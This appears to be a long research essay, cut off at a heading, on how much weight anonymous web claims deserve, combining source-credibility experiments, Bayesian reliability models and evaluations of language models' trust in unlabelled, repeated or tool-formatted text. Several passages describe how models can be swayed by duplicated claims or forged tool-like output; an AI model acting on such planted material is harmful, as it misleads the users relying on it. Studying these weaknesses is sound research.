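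When nobody else answers for a claim, the person who passes it on bears more of the responsibility. *Anonymous testimony and epistemic responsibility* argues that the hearer alone is responsible for deciding whether to accept an anonymous report, and is accountable for it if she repeats it. The thesis also warns against guessing who the speaker was. If the agent told the buyer that a disgruntled employee had probably written the page, it might damage a real person's reputation without learning anything about the fire.

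### What a source's name does to readers' beliefs

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment on source credibility, done at Yale. History students received booklets of four short articles, on antihistamine sales, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas, each with the name of its supposed author or publication at the end. Each article had two versions that used much the same facts to support opposite conclusions. The researchers attributed each version to a trusted source for some students and to a distrusted one for others. For example, 94% of the students rated the physicist Robert Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% said the same of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

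The students gave their opinions five days before the reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Sixty-one of them attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings. Immediately after reading, opinions had moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. Four weeks later, the gap had closed. The effect varied by topic. For atomic submarines the immediate figures were 36% and 0%, but for cinemas the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive, with 17% against 13%.

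The students answered 84.0% of factual questions correctly after reading articles attributed to trusted sources and 81.5% after reading articles attributed to distrusted ones, which was not a significant difference. Hovland and Weiss concluded that readers learn what a distrusted source says but resist accepting it.

Hovland and Weiss's experiment is often a starting point for discussions of source credibility, but it is little help with missing sources. It had no neutral condition, as they acknowledged in a footnote, so the gap could have come from trust in Oppenheimer, distrust of *Pravda* or both. The experiment also doesn't show how far the students *should* have followed a trusted name. Some read under Oppenheimer's name that a practicable atomic submarine was possible and others that it wasn't, so following him could not have been right for both groups.

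*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of evidence and found that highly credible sources generally persuade better, but that credibility makes a source less persuasive under some conditions. Researchers had mostly looked for those conditions in the message and its audience. A psychology textbook from Macmillan defines a credible source as one that people see as both expert and trustworthy, and a source can be one without the other. A night-shift worker at the warehouse would be well placed to know about a fire but might hold a grudge against the owner. If her name is missing from the claim, nobody can assess her knowledge or her motive.

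*Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (1998) comes closer to testing a missing source, because it pools experiments that compared a message citing its sources with the same message without the citations. In 13 comparisons that changed nothing else, with 2,106 participants, the correlation between citing sources and persuasion was only 0.073 (0 means no relationship). In four comparisons that measured how credible people found the message or its author, the correlation was 0.169. Citations may therefore improve credibility ratings more than they persuade, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and four comparisons are very few. Most of the cited sources were also good. Citing poor sources seemed to persuade less than citing none in one experiment, but it persuaded more in another.

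### What a missing name does to ratings of the news

Experiments on news stories usually measure how credible readers find a story rather than whether they believe its claims. Pjesivac and Rui (2014) tested 620 people in the United States and China and found that people in both countries rated stories with only anonymous sources as less credible. But Smith (2007), in *Impact Of Unnamed Sources On Credibility Not Certain*, found similar ratings for the named and unnamed versions of a whistle-blowing story, possibly because readers expect whistle-blowers to hide their names.

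According to the Brechner Center's *Study* (2025), Jessica Sparks and A. Jay Wagner showed 1,210 US residents routine stories about bridge safety, food recalls and water quality. Readers found the stories most credible when they cited public records obtained through freedom of information requests. They rated stories that cited social media lowest, about the same as stories that cited no source.

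Gallup's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) showed articles to 3,432 users, with the news outlet's name visible to some and hidden from others. The articles got lower trust ratings when the name was visible. Gallup had predicted this, expecting the names to remind people of outlets they distrusted. So although a missing name looks bad next to a public record, it can look better than the name of an outlet the reader dislikes.

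Readers in the same experiment could also learn something from the text alone. Nieman Lab (2018) reports that Breitbart News, 100PercentFedUp and Media Matters got the lowest trust ratings even from people who couldn't see the outlet's name. Unlabelled articles from Vox scored about as well as those from the Associated Press and the *New York Times*. The ratings don't show whether readers were responding to accuracy, a professional tone or politics they disliked.

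### When trust moves and opinion does not

Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, retested the idea behind the Yale experiment and added the neutral condition it lacked. They invented a news outlet called 24hr Nation so that nobody could have an opinion of it beforehand. In autumn 2020 they told some of their 2,497 American participants that it had won an award for independent journalism, and others that it had won a mock prize for bad journalism. About a week later, they reinforced this with a matching good or bad report from an invented media watchdog. A control group saw only the name and logo. Participants then read opinion articles from the outlet or, for comparison, articles on unrelated subjects.

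The reputations changed how much people trusted the outlet. Those who had read bad things about it trusted it 0.55 points less than the control group did on a five-point scale. About six days later, the effects on trust were roughly half as strong. The effects on opinion were much less consistent. An article in favour of subsidizing shorter working hours did not measurably change support at first, but by the next survey it had raised support by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. The outlet's reputation had no detectable influence on this increase.

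Reputation seemed to matter more for two partisan topics. An article supporting trade protection moved readers 0.18 points away from its position when they knew only the outlet's name, but 0.38 points towards it when they had read good things about the outlet. A similar pattern for an article on gun rights was no longer statistically significant after Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess adjusted for differences between participants. Even a bad reputation seemed to make the trade article more persuasive than no reputation. The researchers suggest that any information about the outlet may have made it more familiar, whether or not it made the outlet more credible. If so, some of what looks like distrust of an unknown source may just be unfamiliarity.

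These articles argued for policies, and a report of a warehouse fire might affect readers differently, since they have fewer convictions about warehouses than about guns. But the gap between trust and opinion is a reason not to judge a reader's caution by what she says about the source, because she can rate the warehouse page as untrustworthy and still rule out the supplier.

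## How much an unknown source should move belief

Experiments on source credibility don't show how much a source should change a reader's beliefs. An agent can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for updating a credence on evidence, if it is willing to put numbers on its uncertainty. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the agent's prior for the warehouse fire is 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. If the page is twice as likely to appear after a fire as without one, the odds become 2 to 19, and the agent's credence rises to just under 0.1.

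The likelihood ratio depends on how reliable the writer is, and the agent doesn't know that either. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the problem to a game in which a player sees balls drawn from one of two urns, one mostly red and the other mostly blue, and has to guess which urn it is. A player who knows the proportions of red and blue in each urn can do this fairly easily, but one who doesn't has to use the same few balls to judge both which urn they came from and how much evidence each ball provides.

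### A source that is either reliable or guessing

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proposed a simple model for scientific instruments that may be faulty. It works for witnesses too, and it needs only three numbers:

- *h* is the agent's prior for the claim.
- *r* is the chance that the source is reliable. A reliable source always gives the true answer.
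- *a* is the chance that an unreliable source would happen to make this claim. An unreliable source is a randomizer, so what it says has no connection with the truth.

Merdes and colleagues think the model is a reasonable minimum for a reader who has no idea how an unreliable source came to say what it said, although real writers who get things wrong don't answer at random. The reader can also be more or less sure that the source is reliable. Setting *r* at 0.4 means there is a 40% chance the source always gets such questions right and a 60% chance it is answering at random, not that it is right 40% of the time.

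If there was a fire, the page could report it for either of two reasons. The source may be reliable, which has probability *r*, or it may be a randomizer that happened to say so, which has probability (1 − *r*)*a*. If there was no fire, a reliable source would not report one, so only a randomizer could have produced the page. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / ((1 − *r*)*a*)

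The same reasoning shows what the report should do to the agent's trust in the source. Before the agent reads the page, the probability that the source is reliable *and* that there was a fire for it to report is *hr*. The probability that the source is a randomizer and reports a fire is (1 − *r*)*a*, whether or not there was one. Once the agent has seen the report, the chance that the source is reliable becomes:

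*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

The agent's new credence in the fire follows from this updated reliability. If the source is reliable, there was a fire. If it is a randomizer, the page is worthless and the agent falls back on its prior. So the new credence is the updated reliability plus the remaining probability times *h*. (Anyone looking up the credence formula in Merdes and colleagues' paper should use the one in the appendix, because the main text misplaces a bracket.)

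The report multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by *h*/*a*. Trust in the source therefore rises exactly when *h* is greater than *a*, meaning that the claim was more likely to be true than a randomizer was to make it. If *h* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5, a report lowers trust to 0.25 when *a* is 0.9 but raises it to 0.75 when *a* is 0.1.

A claim that the agent thought unlikely can still make the source look better, if someone who knew nothing would have been even less likely to come up with it. This is easy to miss because people often describe the model as one in which surprising claims make a source less trustworthy. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), for example, puts the dividing line at a prior of 0.5, which is correct only when *a* is 0.5, a common default.

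### The warehouse fire in numbers

Suppose the agent starts with *h* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.4, meaning it thinks the bad news is unlikely and the page is somewhat more likely to be noise than to come from a reliable writer. These inputs are illustrative, and 0.05 is a high prior for a warehouse fire.

If the page's only claim is that the supplier has had serious trouble in Rotterdam, a writer who knew nothing might easily have written the same, so we can set *a* to 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The agent's credence rises from 0.05 to 0.11, and its trust in the source falls from 0.4 to about 0.06.

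Now suppose the page says that the Rotterdam warehouse burned down on 3 March. A randomizer would rarely pick that story, so let *a* be 0.02. The likelihood ratio is now 0.412/0.012, or about 34. The agent's credence rises to 0.64 and its trust in the source to 0.625.

The comparison is too favorable to the specific claim, because it uses the same prior for both claims. A fire on a particular day is much less likely than serious trouble of some kind. If the prior for the fire were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the agent's final probability would be only 0.15.

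Adding detail usually lowers both *h* and *a*, and it makes the source look more reliable only if it lowers *a* by a larger factor. A date by itself does little, because an inventor could have chosen from as many days as the warehouse could have burned down on. A detail that outsiders would be unlikely to guess, such as the name of the night supervisor, would do more if the agent could check it.

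A page might also report only a sign of a fire. Bovens and Hartmann's full model includes this extra step, in which the source reports something that makes the hypothesis more likely but doesn't prove it. Suppose the page says the warehouse has stopped accepting deliveries, which has a 0.9 chance of happening after a fire and a 0.1 chance otherwise. With the original prior and *a* = 0.02, the agent's credence in a fire rises to 0.27 instead of 0.64, because even a perfectly reliable report that deliveries have stopped wouldn't establish why.

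### Discounting a report and believing the opposite

An agent that raises its credence in a fire only from 0.05 to 0.11 is discounting the report, but it still thinks a fire is more likely than before. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a report can never lower the agent's credence below the prior, because the worst possible source is noise, which gives the agent no reason to change its credence.

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau lists this treatment of unreliable sources as one of the model's two limitations. This limitation matters on the web, where some writers are more misleading than random noise. A rival bidder, for example, might invent a fire and choose convincing details.

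Suppose the agent shifts 0.05 of the 0.6 probability it had assigned to randomizers to a planter, who makes the claim only if it is false. If there was a fire, the chance of seeing the specific claim is 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.411, almost the same as before. If there was no fire, the chance rises from 0.012 to 0.55 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.061. The likelihood ratio drops from 34 to under 7, and the agent's credence in the fire falls from 0.64 to 0.26. The agent should now think there is about a 60% chance that a planter wrote the page.

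The same planter barely lowers the agent's credence in the vague claim, from 0.11 to 0.10, because randomizers would already have made that claim so often that a few deliberate lies add little to the total. The specific claim was stronger evidence because a source was unlikely to make it by accident, but a planter makes it on purpose. So a small chance of deliberate deception can cancel most of what an agent would otherwise gain from specific details.

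Even so, 0.26 is five times the prior. The page would lower the probability of the fire only if the agent thought the writer was more likely to be a planter than a reliable writer. Randomizers make the claim equally often whether it is true or false, so they don't affect this comparison. If *r* is 0.4, the planter's share would also have to exceed 0.4. That might be a sensible estimate for a site known for smearing companies, but not for a page the agent knows nothing about.

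### Sources that may be systematically wrong

Erik Olsson's *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2011) describes Laputa, a computer simulation in which people exchange messages about whether something is true. Each person has a "trust function" for each source, which spreads her credence over all possible reliabilities from 0 to 1. A source at 1 is always right, a source at 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and a source at 0 is always wrong. Merdes and colleagues call sources below 0.5, which are usually wrong, "anti-reliable", since a reader who knew a source was anti-reliable could learn the truth by believing the opposite of what it said.

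A report's effect on the odds of a claim depends only on the average of the reader's trust function. If the average is *M*, the report multiplies the odds by *M*/(1 − *M*). An average of two-thirds doubles the odds, one-half leaves them unchanged, and anything lower reduces them. The report also shifts the trust function towards higher reliabilities if the reader already thought the claim more likely than not, and towards lower ones if she thought it less likely than not. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson 2020) sets out the four combinations of trust and prior belief, which have the following effects on credence in the claim.

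| | Average trust above 0.5 | Average trust below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The reader thought the claim likely | Credence rises, trust rises | Credence falls, trust rises |
| The reader thought the claim unlikely | Credence rises, trust falls | Credence falls, trust falls |

This can go wrong quickly when an agent reads surprising news. Suppose its trust function for the warehouse site has an average of two-thirds and the shape Merdes and colleagues use in their simulations. The agent gave the fire a prior of 0.05, so after reading the page it raises its credence to about 0.1 and lowers its average trust to 0.52. If the site then makes an unrelated claim that the agent also puts at 0.05, average trust falls to 0.42. The agent would then treat the site's next claim as evidence against that claim. If the agent already put that next claim at 0.95, average trust would recover to about 0.51, but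 another surprising claim would lower it further. Trust falls in this example even though the agent has found no errors on the site, and the first two claims may both have been true.

Two readers can also disagree more after reading the same claim. In one of Olsson's examples, Mary gives a claim a credence of 0.75 and its source an average trust of 0.54, slightly better than chance. John gives the claim 0.25 and the source 0.46. When the source asserts the claim, the formula raises Mary's credence to 0.78 and lowers John's to 0.22. Olsson argues that this can be rational, since both applied Bayes' rule to their own priors. That may be so, but one of them has moved away from the truth, and a developer who wants an accurate agent has to care which.

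### Learning whom to trust from one's own beliefs

An agent can learn how reliable a source is in two ways. It can compare the source's past claims with what actually happened, as researchers do when they evaluate a pregnancy test. Merdes and colleagues call this outcome-based estimation. If the agent can't find out what happened, it can compare the claims with what it already believes, which they call expectation-based updating. Bovens and Hartmann's model and Olsson's both work in this second way. An agent reading a single unsigned page has little besides its existing beliefs to judge the page by.

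Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that each received ten reports on a yes-or-no question from a single source. They varied both the source's true reliability and how often the answer was yes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each combination 1,000 times. One agent used Bovens and Hartmann's model, updating after every report, another used Olsson's, and a third never changed its trust in the source. All three started with trust at about two-thirds. A fourth agent knew the source's true reliability. The researchers scored each agent by the squared difference between its final credence and the truth.

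When the agents started with a credence of 0.5 in the claim, the two that updated their trust were almost equally accurate, and neither did much better than the one that never changed it. None of the three could cope with a source that was usually wrong, even though Olsson's model can represent one. Suppose a consistent liar says "no" ten times when the answer is "yes". The agent trusts the liar a little at first, so it starts to believe "no". The next "no" then matches its belief, which makes the liar look more reliable.

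Olsson's 2011 simulations were more encouraging. In networks of people who said the opposite of what they believed, the average credence in the truth still rose by 0.098, compared with 0.292 in networks of truth-tellers. Olsson explains that members tended to identify the liars over time and learned from them by believing the opposite. But his simulated people could also investigate the question themselves, and their investigations were usually accurate. The agents in Merdes and colleagues' study could rely only on the source. This probably explains the difference, and it suggests that an agent could learn more from one independent check on the warehouse than from repeatedly adjusting its trust in the page.

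Knowing the base rate, or how often claims of that kind are true, helped less than one might expect. When the base rate was very high or very low, Olsson's agent estimated the source's reliability quite well, and it did noticeably better than the others with sources that were usually wrong. But when the source was very reliable, it did worse than the others because it relied so heavily on the base rate that it almost ignored the reports. This should worry anyone building an agent to look for rare events such as warehouse fires, because an agent that judges sources by its expectations will tend to distrust the people who correctly report them.

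Merdes and colleagues also point out that updating trust after every report isn't strictly correct. Once the agent has read one report, its beliefs about the claim and about the source are no longer independent, and treating them as independent can make the result depend on the order of the reports. The correct method is to keep all the reports and recalculate from the original priors each time. They think this is unrealistic, though it should be easier for a program that logs everything it reads than for a person.

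Recalculating would remove the order effects, but the result would still depend on the agent's initial trust. Suppose an instrument gives 1,000 readings on the same yes-or-no question, and 800 of them are "yes". The answer may be yes, with the instrument right 80% of the time, or no, with the instrument wrong 80% of the time. The readings fit both explanations equally well, so the agent's choice between them depends on its priors, and more readings of the same kind won't help it decide.

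In Bovens and Hartmann's original version, by contrast, a single contradiction shows that the source can't be perfectly reliable. If the page says in one paragraph that the warehouse burned down and in another that it didn't, the agent must treat the source as a randomizer and go back to its prior. That seems too harsh for a page with one careless sentence.

### How people judge claims and sources together

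Collins and colleagues tested whether people do anything like this. In one experiment, 99 people, recruited largely through Lund University's email lists, read short claims on six topics and rated how convincing each was from 0 to 10. They then learned who had made each claim and rated it again. For the claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, some participants heard that the source was Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, and others that it was Michael, a drug addict. Another group of 131 people rated the source's reliability first, then read his claim and rated his reliability again. Some read an expected claim, such as the advice to drink plenty of fluids, and others read an unexpected one.

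The researchers repeated both experiments, with 79 people in each, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The average changes in the ratings were as follows.

| What changed | Lund participants | Mechanical Turk participants |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, given a reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, given an unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
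| Trust in the source, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

All of these effects were clear except the last, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. So people use a claim to judge its source as well as using the source to judge the claim, though the evidence that surprising claims damage trust is mixed.

A further experiment, with 416 people, never mentioned reliability. Participants read that someone had made an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a second, neutral claim from the same person. They rated the second claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. A comparison group that read only the neutral claim gave ratings close to those of people who first read an expected claim. Unexpected claims may therefore lower a speaker's credibility more than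 expected claims raise it, but the differences from the comparison group weren't clear enough to settle this.

Collins and colleagues think belief dropped after an unreliable source because people treated the unreliable speakers as anti-reliable. They take the drop as support for Olsson's model, since Bovens and Hartmann's allows no such drop. But participants first rated the claim with no source at all, and they may have assumed that whoever made it was a normal, fairly honest person. Learning that he was unreliable would then remove that assumption without making anyone think that the opposite of the claim was true. If so, participants were giving unattributed claims some credit by default. A drug addict who recommends valium may also seem to have a motive, which would make him more like the planter than like a randomizer.

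Belief in a claim can rise while trust in its source falls, as it did for the vague warehouse claim. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, found this in people too. They told 100 participants that a UK stock market crash had historically had a 5% chance of happening in any six-month period, but the participants on average put the chance of one in the next six months at 29%. Reading that an economist was completely certain it would happen made them think a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. When a biologist predicted something they already expected, growth in Norway's salmon population, their trust in the biologist did not change significantly (0.73 to 0.75).

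Neither study asked participants how likely an ignorant speaker would have been to say the same thing. The results therefore show that expectations affect trust, but they don't test the model's more precise prediction that trust rises when *h* is greater than *a*.

### Where the initial trust should come from

The biggest gap in both models is that neither provides a way to set the agent's initial trust. I simply chose *r* = 0.4 in the warehouse example, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. With the prior still at 0.05 and no planters, the agent's final credence would be as follows.

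| Initial chance that the source is reliable | Vague claim (*a* = 0.5) | Specific claim (*a* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.91 |

For an agent that knows nothing about a source, a starting value of 0.5 means different things in the two models. In Bovens and Hartmann's, it means an even chance that the source is perfectly reliable, and the agent's belief in the specific claim would rise to 0.73. In Olsson's, an agent that spreads its trust evenly over every reliability from 0 to 1 has an average of 0.5, and its belief would stay at 0.05 regardless of what was on the page. Both starting points seem neutral, so the agent can't decide how far to move its belief just by trying to be neutral.

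Merdes and colleagues suggest that what people say is more likely to be true than not, because communication would otherwise not be worth the trouble. This is a reasonable argument for some initial trust, and non-reductionists about testimony would welcome it. But it is about communication on average, and gives much less reason to trust one page that an agent found while searching for bad news about a company, particularly if somebody might profit from the bad news. As Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) point out in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, people on social media may know nothing about a source and often can't look up its past forecasts.

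When an agent has no track record for a page, I think the best substitute is the track record of similar pages. A developer could collect claims from unsigned pages on comparable sites, wait until the truth is known, and count how many were right. This would give reductionists the evidence they ask for and avoid the circularity of judging sources by the agent's own beliefs.

But the developer shouldn't use the resulting percentage as *r*. If most claims on a site were 90% likely anyway, writers who knew nothing would still be right nine times out of ten. The developer needs to measure how much better the site does than that. The developer would also have to decide which pages count as similar. Unsigned port notices may be much more reliable than unsigned pages in general, and the warehouse page could belong to either group. And if agents came to trust unsigned port notices, planters would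 have more reason to write them.

Applying a model of instruments to web pages also causes a problem. A thermometer gives a reading whenever someone looks at it, but nobody asked the writer of the warehouse page whether there had been a fire, and many reliable writers would never have mentioned it. If only one in ten reliable writers would have mentioned it, and *a* is still 0.02, the agent's belief after reading the specific claim is 0.19 instead of 0.64. But most unreliable writers would not have written about the warehouse either, which lowers *a* and raises the agent's belief again. The agent has to estimate how likely reliable and unreliable writers each are to make the claim on the kind of page that its search would turn up.

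An error in the initial trust isn't always harmful. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) reports simulations in which people who misjudge the quality of evidence still reach accurate beliefs under some conditions, though under others no strategy helps. An agent with no record of similar pages can try several values of *r* and see whether its conclusion changes. For the vague claim, credence stays below a third even when *r* is 0.8, so the agent can safely say that trouble in Rotterdam is less likely than not. For the specific claim, credence ranges from 0.26 to 0.91. The agent should tell the user that the answer depends mainly on who wrote the page, and use its remaining effort to identify the writer or check the fire some other way.

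## What language models do when the source label is missing

An AI agent reading the warehouse page may depart from Bayes' rule because of tendencies its language model learned in training. Researchers can study these tendencies by changing the source label on a claim while keeping the claim the same. Their results suggest that a missing label counts against a claim when a labelled claim contradicts it, but much less when nothing contradicts it.

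### Choosing between two tables

Schuster and colleagues ran the most direct test of a missing label. To make pairs of conflicting tables, they started with 373 fictional people, companies and other entities and changed one value at a time, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters. One of the researchers checked every variant by hand and removed the implausible ones, such as a married child. This left 7,440 pairs of tables in which neither version was obviously more likely than the other.

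The researchers gave the pairs of tables to 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model had to answer a question about the disputed value with A or B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter, first with no source information and then with a source for each table. Their preference score is the change in that probability. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 0.55 without labels and 0.75 when table A comes from a newspaper and table B from a private person, the score is 20 percentage points in the newspaper's favour. Subtracting the unlabelled result removes any preference the model has for the value itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first table wouldn't look like trust in a source.

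In some trials, one table had a named source and the other had the line "No source available". All 13 models shifted towards the named source, even when it was a private person or a randomly generated username.

When both tables had named sources, the models ranked the sources similarly. Government agencies came first, then newspapers, with private people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

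A developer can't reliably discover these preferences by asking the model. When the researchers asked models which of two sources was more credible, the answers usually showed the same preference as the models' behaviour, only more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's answer clearly contradicted its behaviour.

Because a forced choice might also create preferences that a model wouldn't otherwise act on, Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". This is the sensible answer when two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source. But eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and the highest average, from Qwen2.5 32B, was only 59%. Adding sources changed these figures little in most models. Eleven models also ranked the sources in the same order as before.

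### How much a bare name is worth

The usual reasons to trust a named writer barely apply in this test, because the models couldn't look anyone up and anyone can invent a username. A username is evidence for a claim only if true claims have such labels more often than false ones do. This may be true of the web as a whole, but the difference is probably small, and it would shrink further if liars learned that any name makes a claim more convincing.

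At least one model seems to weight bare names far more heavily than this. Gemma 3 4B shifted 29.6 points towards a government agency when the other table had no source, but only 3.4 points when the other table came from a social media user. So for this model, whether a table has a label seems to matter much more than whose label it is. Starting from an even chance, a shift of 29.6 points would take a model to about 80%, or odds of four to one. An authentic government record could easily justify those odds, but a random username probably couldn't justify anything close to them.

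The label "No source available" marks an expected source as missing, whereas a page that has lost its byline usually has no such notice. The models may have been reacting partly to this warning. Comparing a table that has a named source with one that has no source line would help separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the missing source.

Models also respond to labels they cannot authenticate. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how far a suggested answer moved models from the answers they already favoured. In arithmetic problems, models moved further when the suggestion appeared as the output of a tool than when a user stated the same number. Giving the tool's output more weight makes sense if the tool is really a calculator, but the model receives only text that looks like a calculator's output, and anyone who can write to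 the model's context may be able to imitate it.

### Repeating a claim can outweigh its source

The preference for institutions was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues showed models one table from a government agency and two identical copies of a contradicting table from social media. The two copies came from different users in one version and from the same user in another. In a third version, the social media table appeared only once, with both usernames in its heading.

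All the models switched to the social media version when they saw two copies with different usernames. That might be reasonable if the two users were independent, but the models also switched when both copies came from the same user, which added no new witness. When two users shared one table, the models stayed with the government's version. The average change was 34 points for two copies from two users, 30 for two copies from one user, and only 6 for two users sharing one table. The models were evidently responding mostly to the repeated text.

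Most models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available", but switched when the unsourced table was repeated. If the same happened with web pages, two copies of the warehouse story could outweigh a port notice that the building was undamaged. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually didn't restore the original preference. Fine-tuning, or further training, worked better in the one small model the researchers tried it on.

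### Told to ignore an unsigned document

Schuster and colleagues' test always gives the model a second table to choose. The SMeL Test also covers cases where the only document with an answer is a dubious one. For the test, Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, in styles ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction. Documents from an "Unknown" source rank lowest on their scale. They tell every model to disregard untrustworthy sources, and they mix the relevant documents with irrelevant web pages.

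The test has three tasks. In the first, a single untrustworthy document answers the question, and the model should say "I don't know". In the second, a trustworthy document and an untrustworthy one give slightly different figures, and the model should give the figure from the trustworthy one. In the third, the model summarizes a trustworthy document and an untrustworthy one, and should leave out anything found only in the untrustworthy one. The error rates for "Unknown" documents were as follows, with *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as the trustworthy source in the last two columns.

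| Model | Answered from the document alone | Didn't give *Britannica*'s figure | Used the document in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 shows the pattern most clearly. When it had both an "Unknown" document and *Britannica*, it almost always chose *Britannica*'s figure, so it could tell the two kinds of document apart. Yet it used the "Unknown" document every time when there was no other answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that all the models could identify the better sources when asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes recognized early in its reasoning that a document was unreliable, then used it anyway.

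A model that rejects an "Unknown" document may be reacting to its rambling, conspiratorial tone rather than to the missing source. Ahdritz and Kleiman's check on real news hints at this. They paired Reuters articles with articles on the same subjects from unreliable sites, labelled the latter "Unknown", and inserted a trivial detail that differed between the two, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents to 28.8% on the real articles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. They suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because their styles were more alike. If so, much of the models' caution with the synthetic documents was a response to style.

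Gemini's figure also shows a problem with the scoring. It answered "I don't know" in 22% of the real-news cases, so nearly all of its errors were probably refusals to choose. The test counts these as hallucinations, a term that usually means made-up content, but a model that answers "I don't know" when two articles disagree about the colour of a shirt hasn't made anything up.

The single-document task, however, always counts refusal as correct, so a program that said "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score. The dubious documents in this task contain the original figure, which Ahdritz and Kleiman altered only for the task with contradictory sources. A model therefore loses marks for repeating a figure that counts as correct in the other task. This is a fair test of whether models follow an instruction to ignore bad sources, but it can't detect a model that trusts too little.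 Detecting that would require soberly written, unsigned documents, some true and some false, and a penalty for rejecting the true ones.

Models may also distrust claims too much. Pradhan and Goley (2026) found in *Trust, but Don't Verify* that warnings that made models trust fabricated statistics less also made them trust valid ones less. In the same study, models read a workplace chat in which one participant's estimate differed from everyone else's. If she gave no method or data, her estimate had almost no influence on the models' own estimates. She was an identified colleague, so the models were discounting a claim that lacked support rather than one that lacked a source, whereas the warehouse page lacks both.

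### Newer models and unsupported records

The models in the SMeL Test are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might be more careful. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. The model had to report the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it had too little information. It always abstained when its context contained no record of the item. When a tool result contained a record that stated a code without supporting evidence, the model gave that code in 25 of 36 trials. Bronder had made the code wrong in 24 of the 36 trials, and the model still gave it in 14 of those.

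Another version of the record carried a label reading "unchecked" and two notices urging caution. The label reduced acceptance from 25 of 36 trials to 18 of 36, a difference that could still be chance. These totals combine right and wrong codes because the model couldn't see which codes were wrong. The label looks useless if only the wrong codes are counted, since the model still gave them in 15 of 24 trials. The results also varied from day to day. Four days later, the model accepted the wrong code from an unlabelled record in only 7 of 24 trials.

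Opus 5 was much more trusting when the user's message announced the records in advance and told it to inspect them. It gave the wrong code in 60 of 60 trials when that code was in ordinary text, and in 57 of 60 when it was in a tool result. Most people would also accept a record that the person asking had pointed them to, so this isn't clearly gullible. In a separate run, Bronder offered the model a reliable tool for checking codes, and it used the tool and answered correctly in all 144 trials. In practice, the model's willingness to check may matter more than how sceptical it is when it can't.

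Newer models have not clearly become better judges of sources either. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a real news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models changed their answers about as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. A site's popularity had roughly twice the effect of its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

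This seems to conflict with the ranking Schuster and colleagues found, but models may be able to tell a newspaper from a random username without being able to tell a good newspaper from a bad one, which is much harder. If so, an agent that finds a publisher's name on the warehouse page could become more confident in the claim because a name is there, without giving enough weight to whose name it is.

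### When an agent picks for the user

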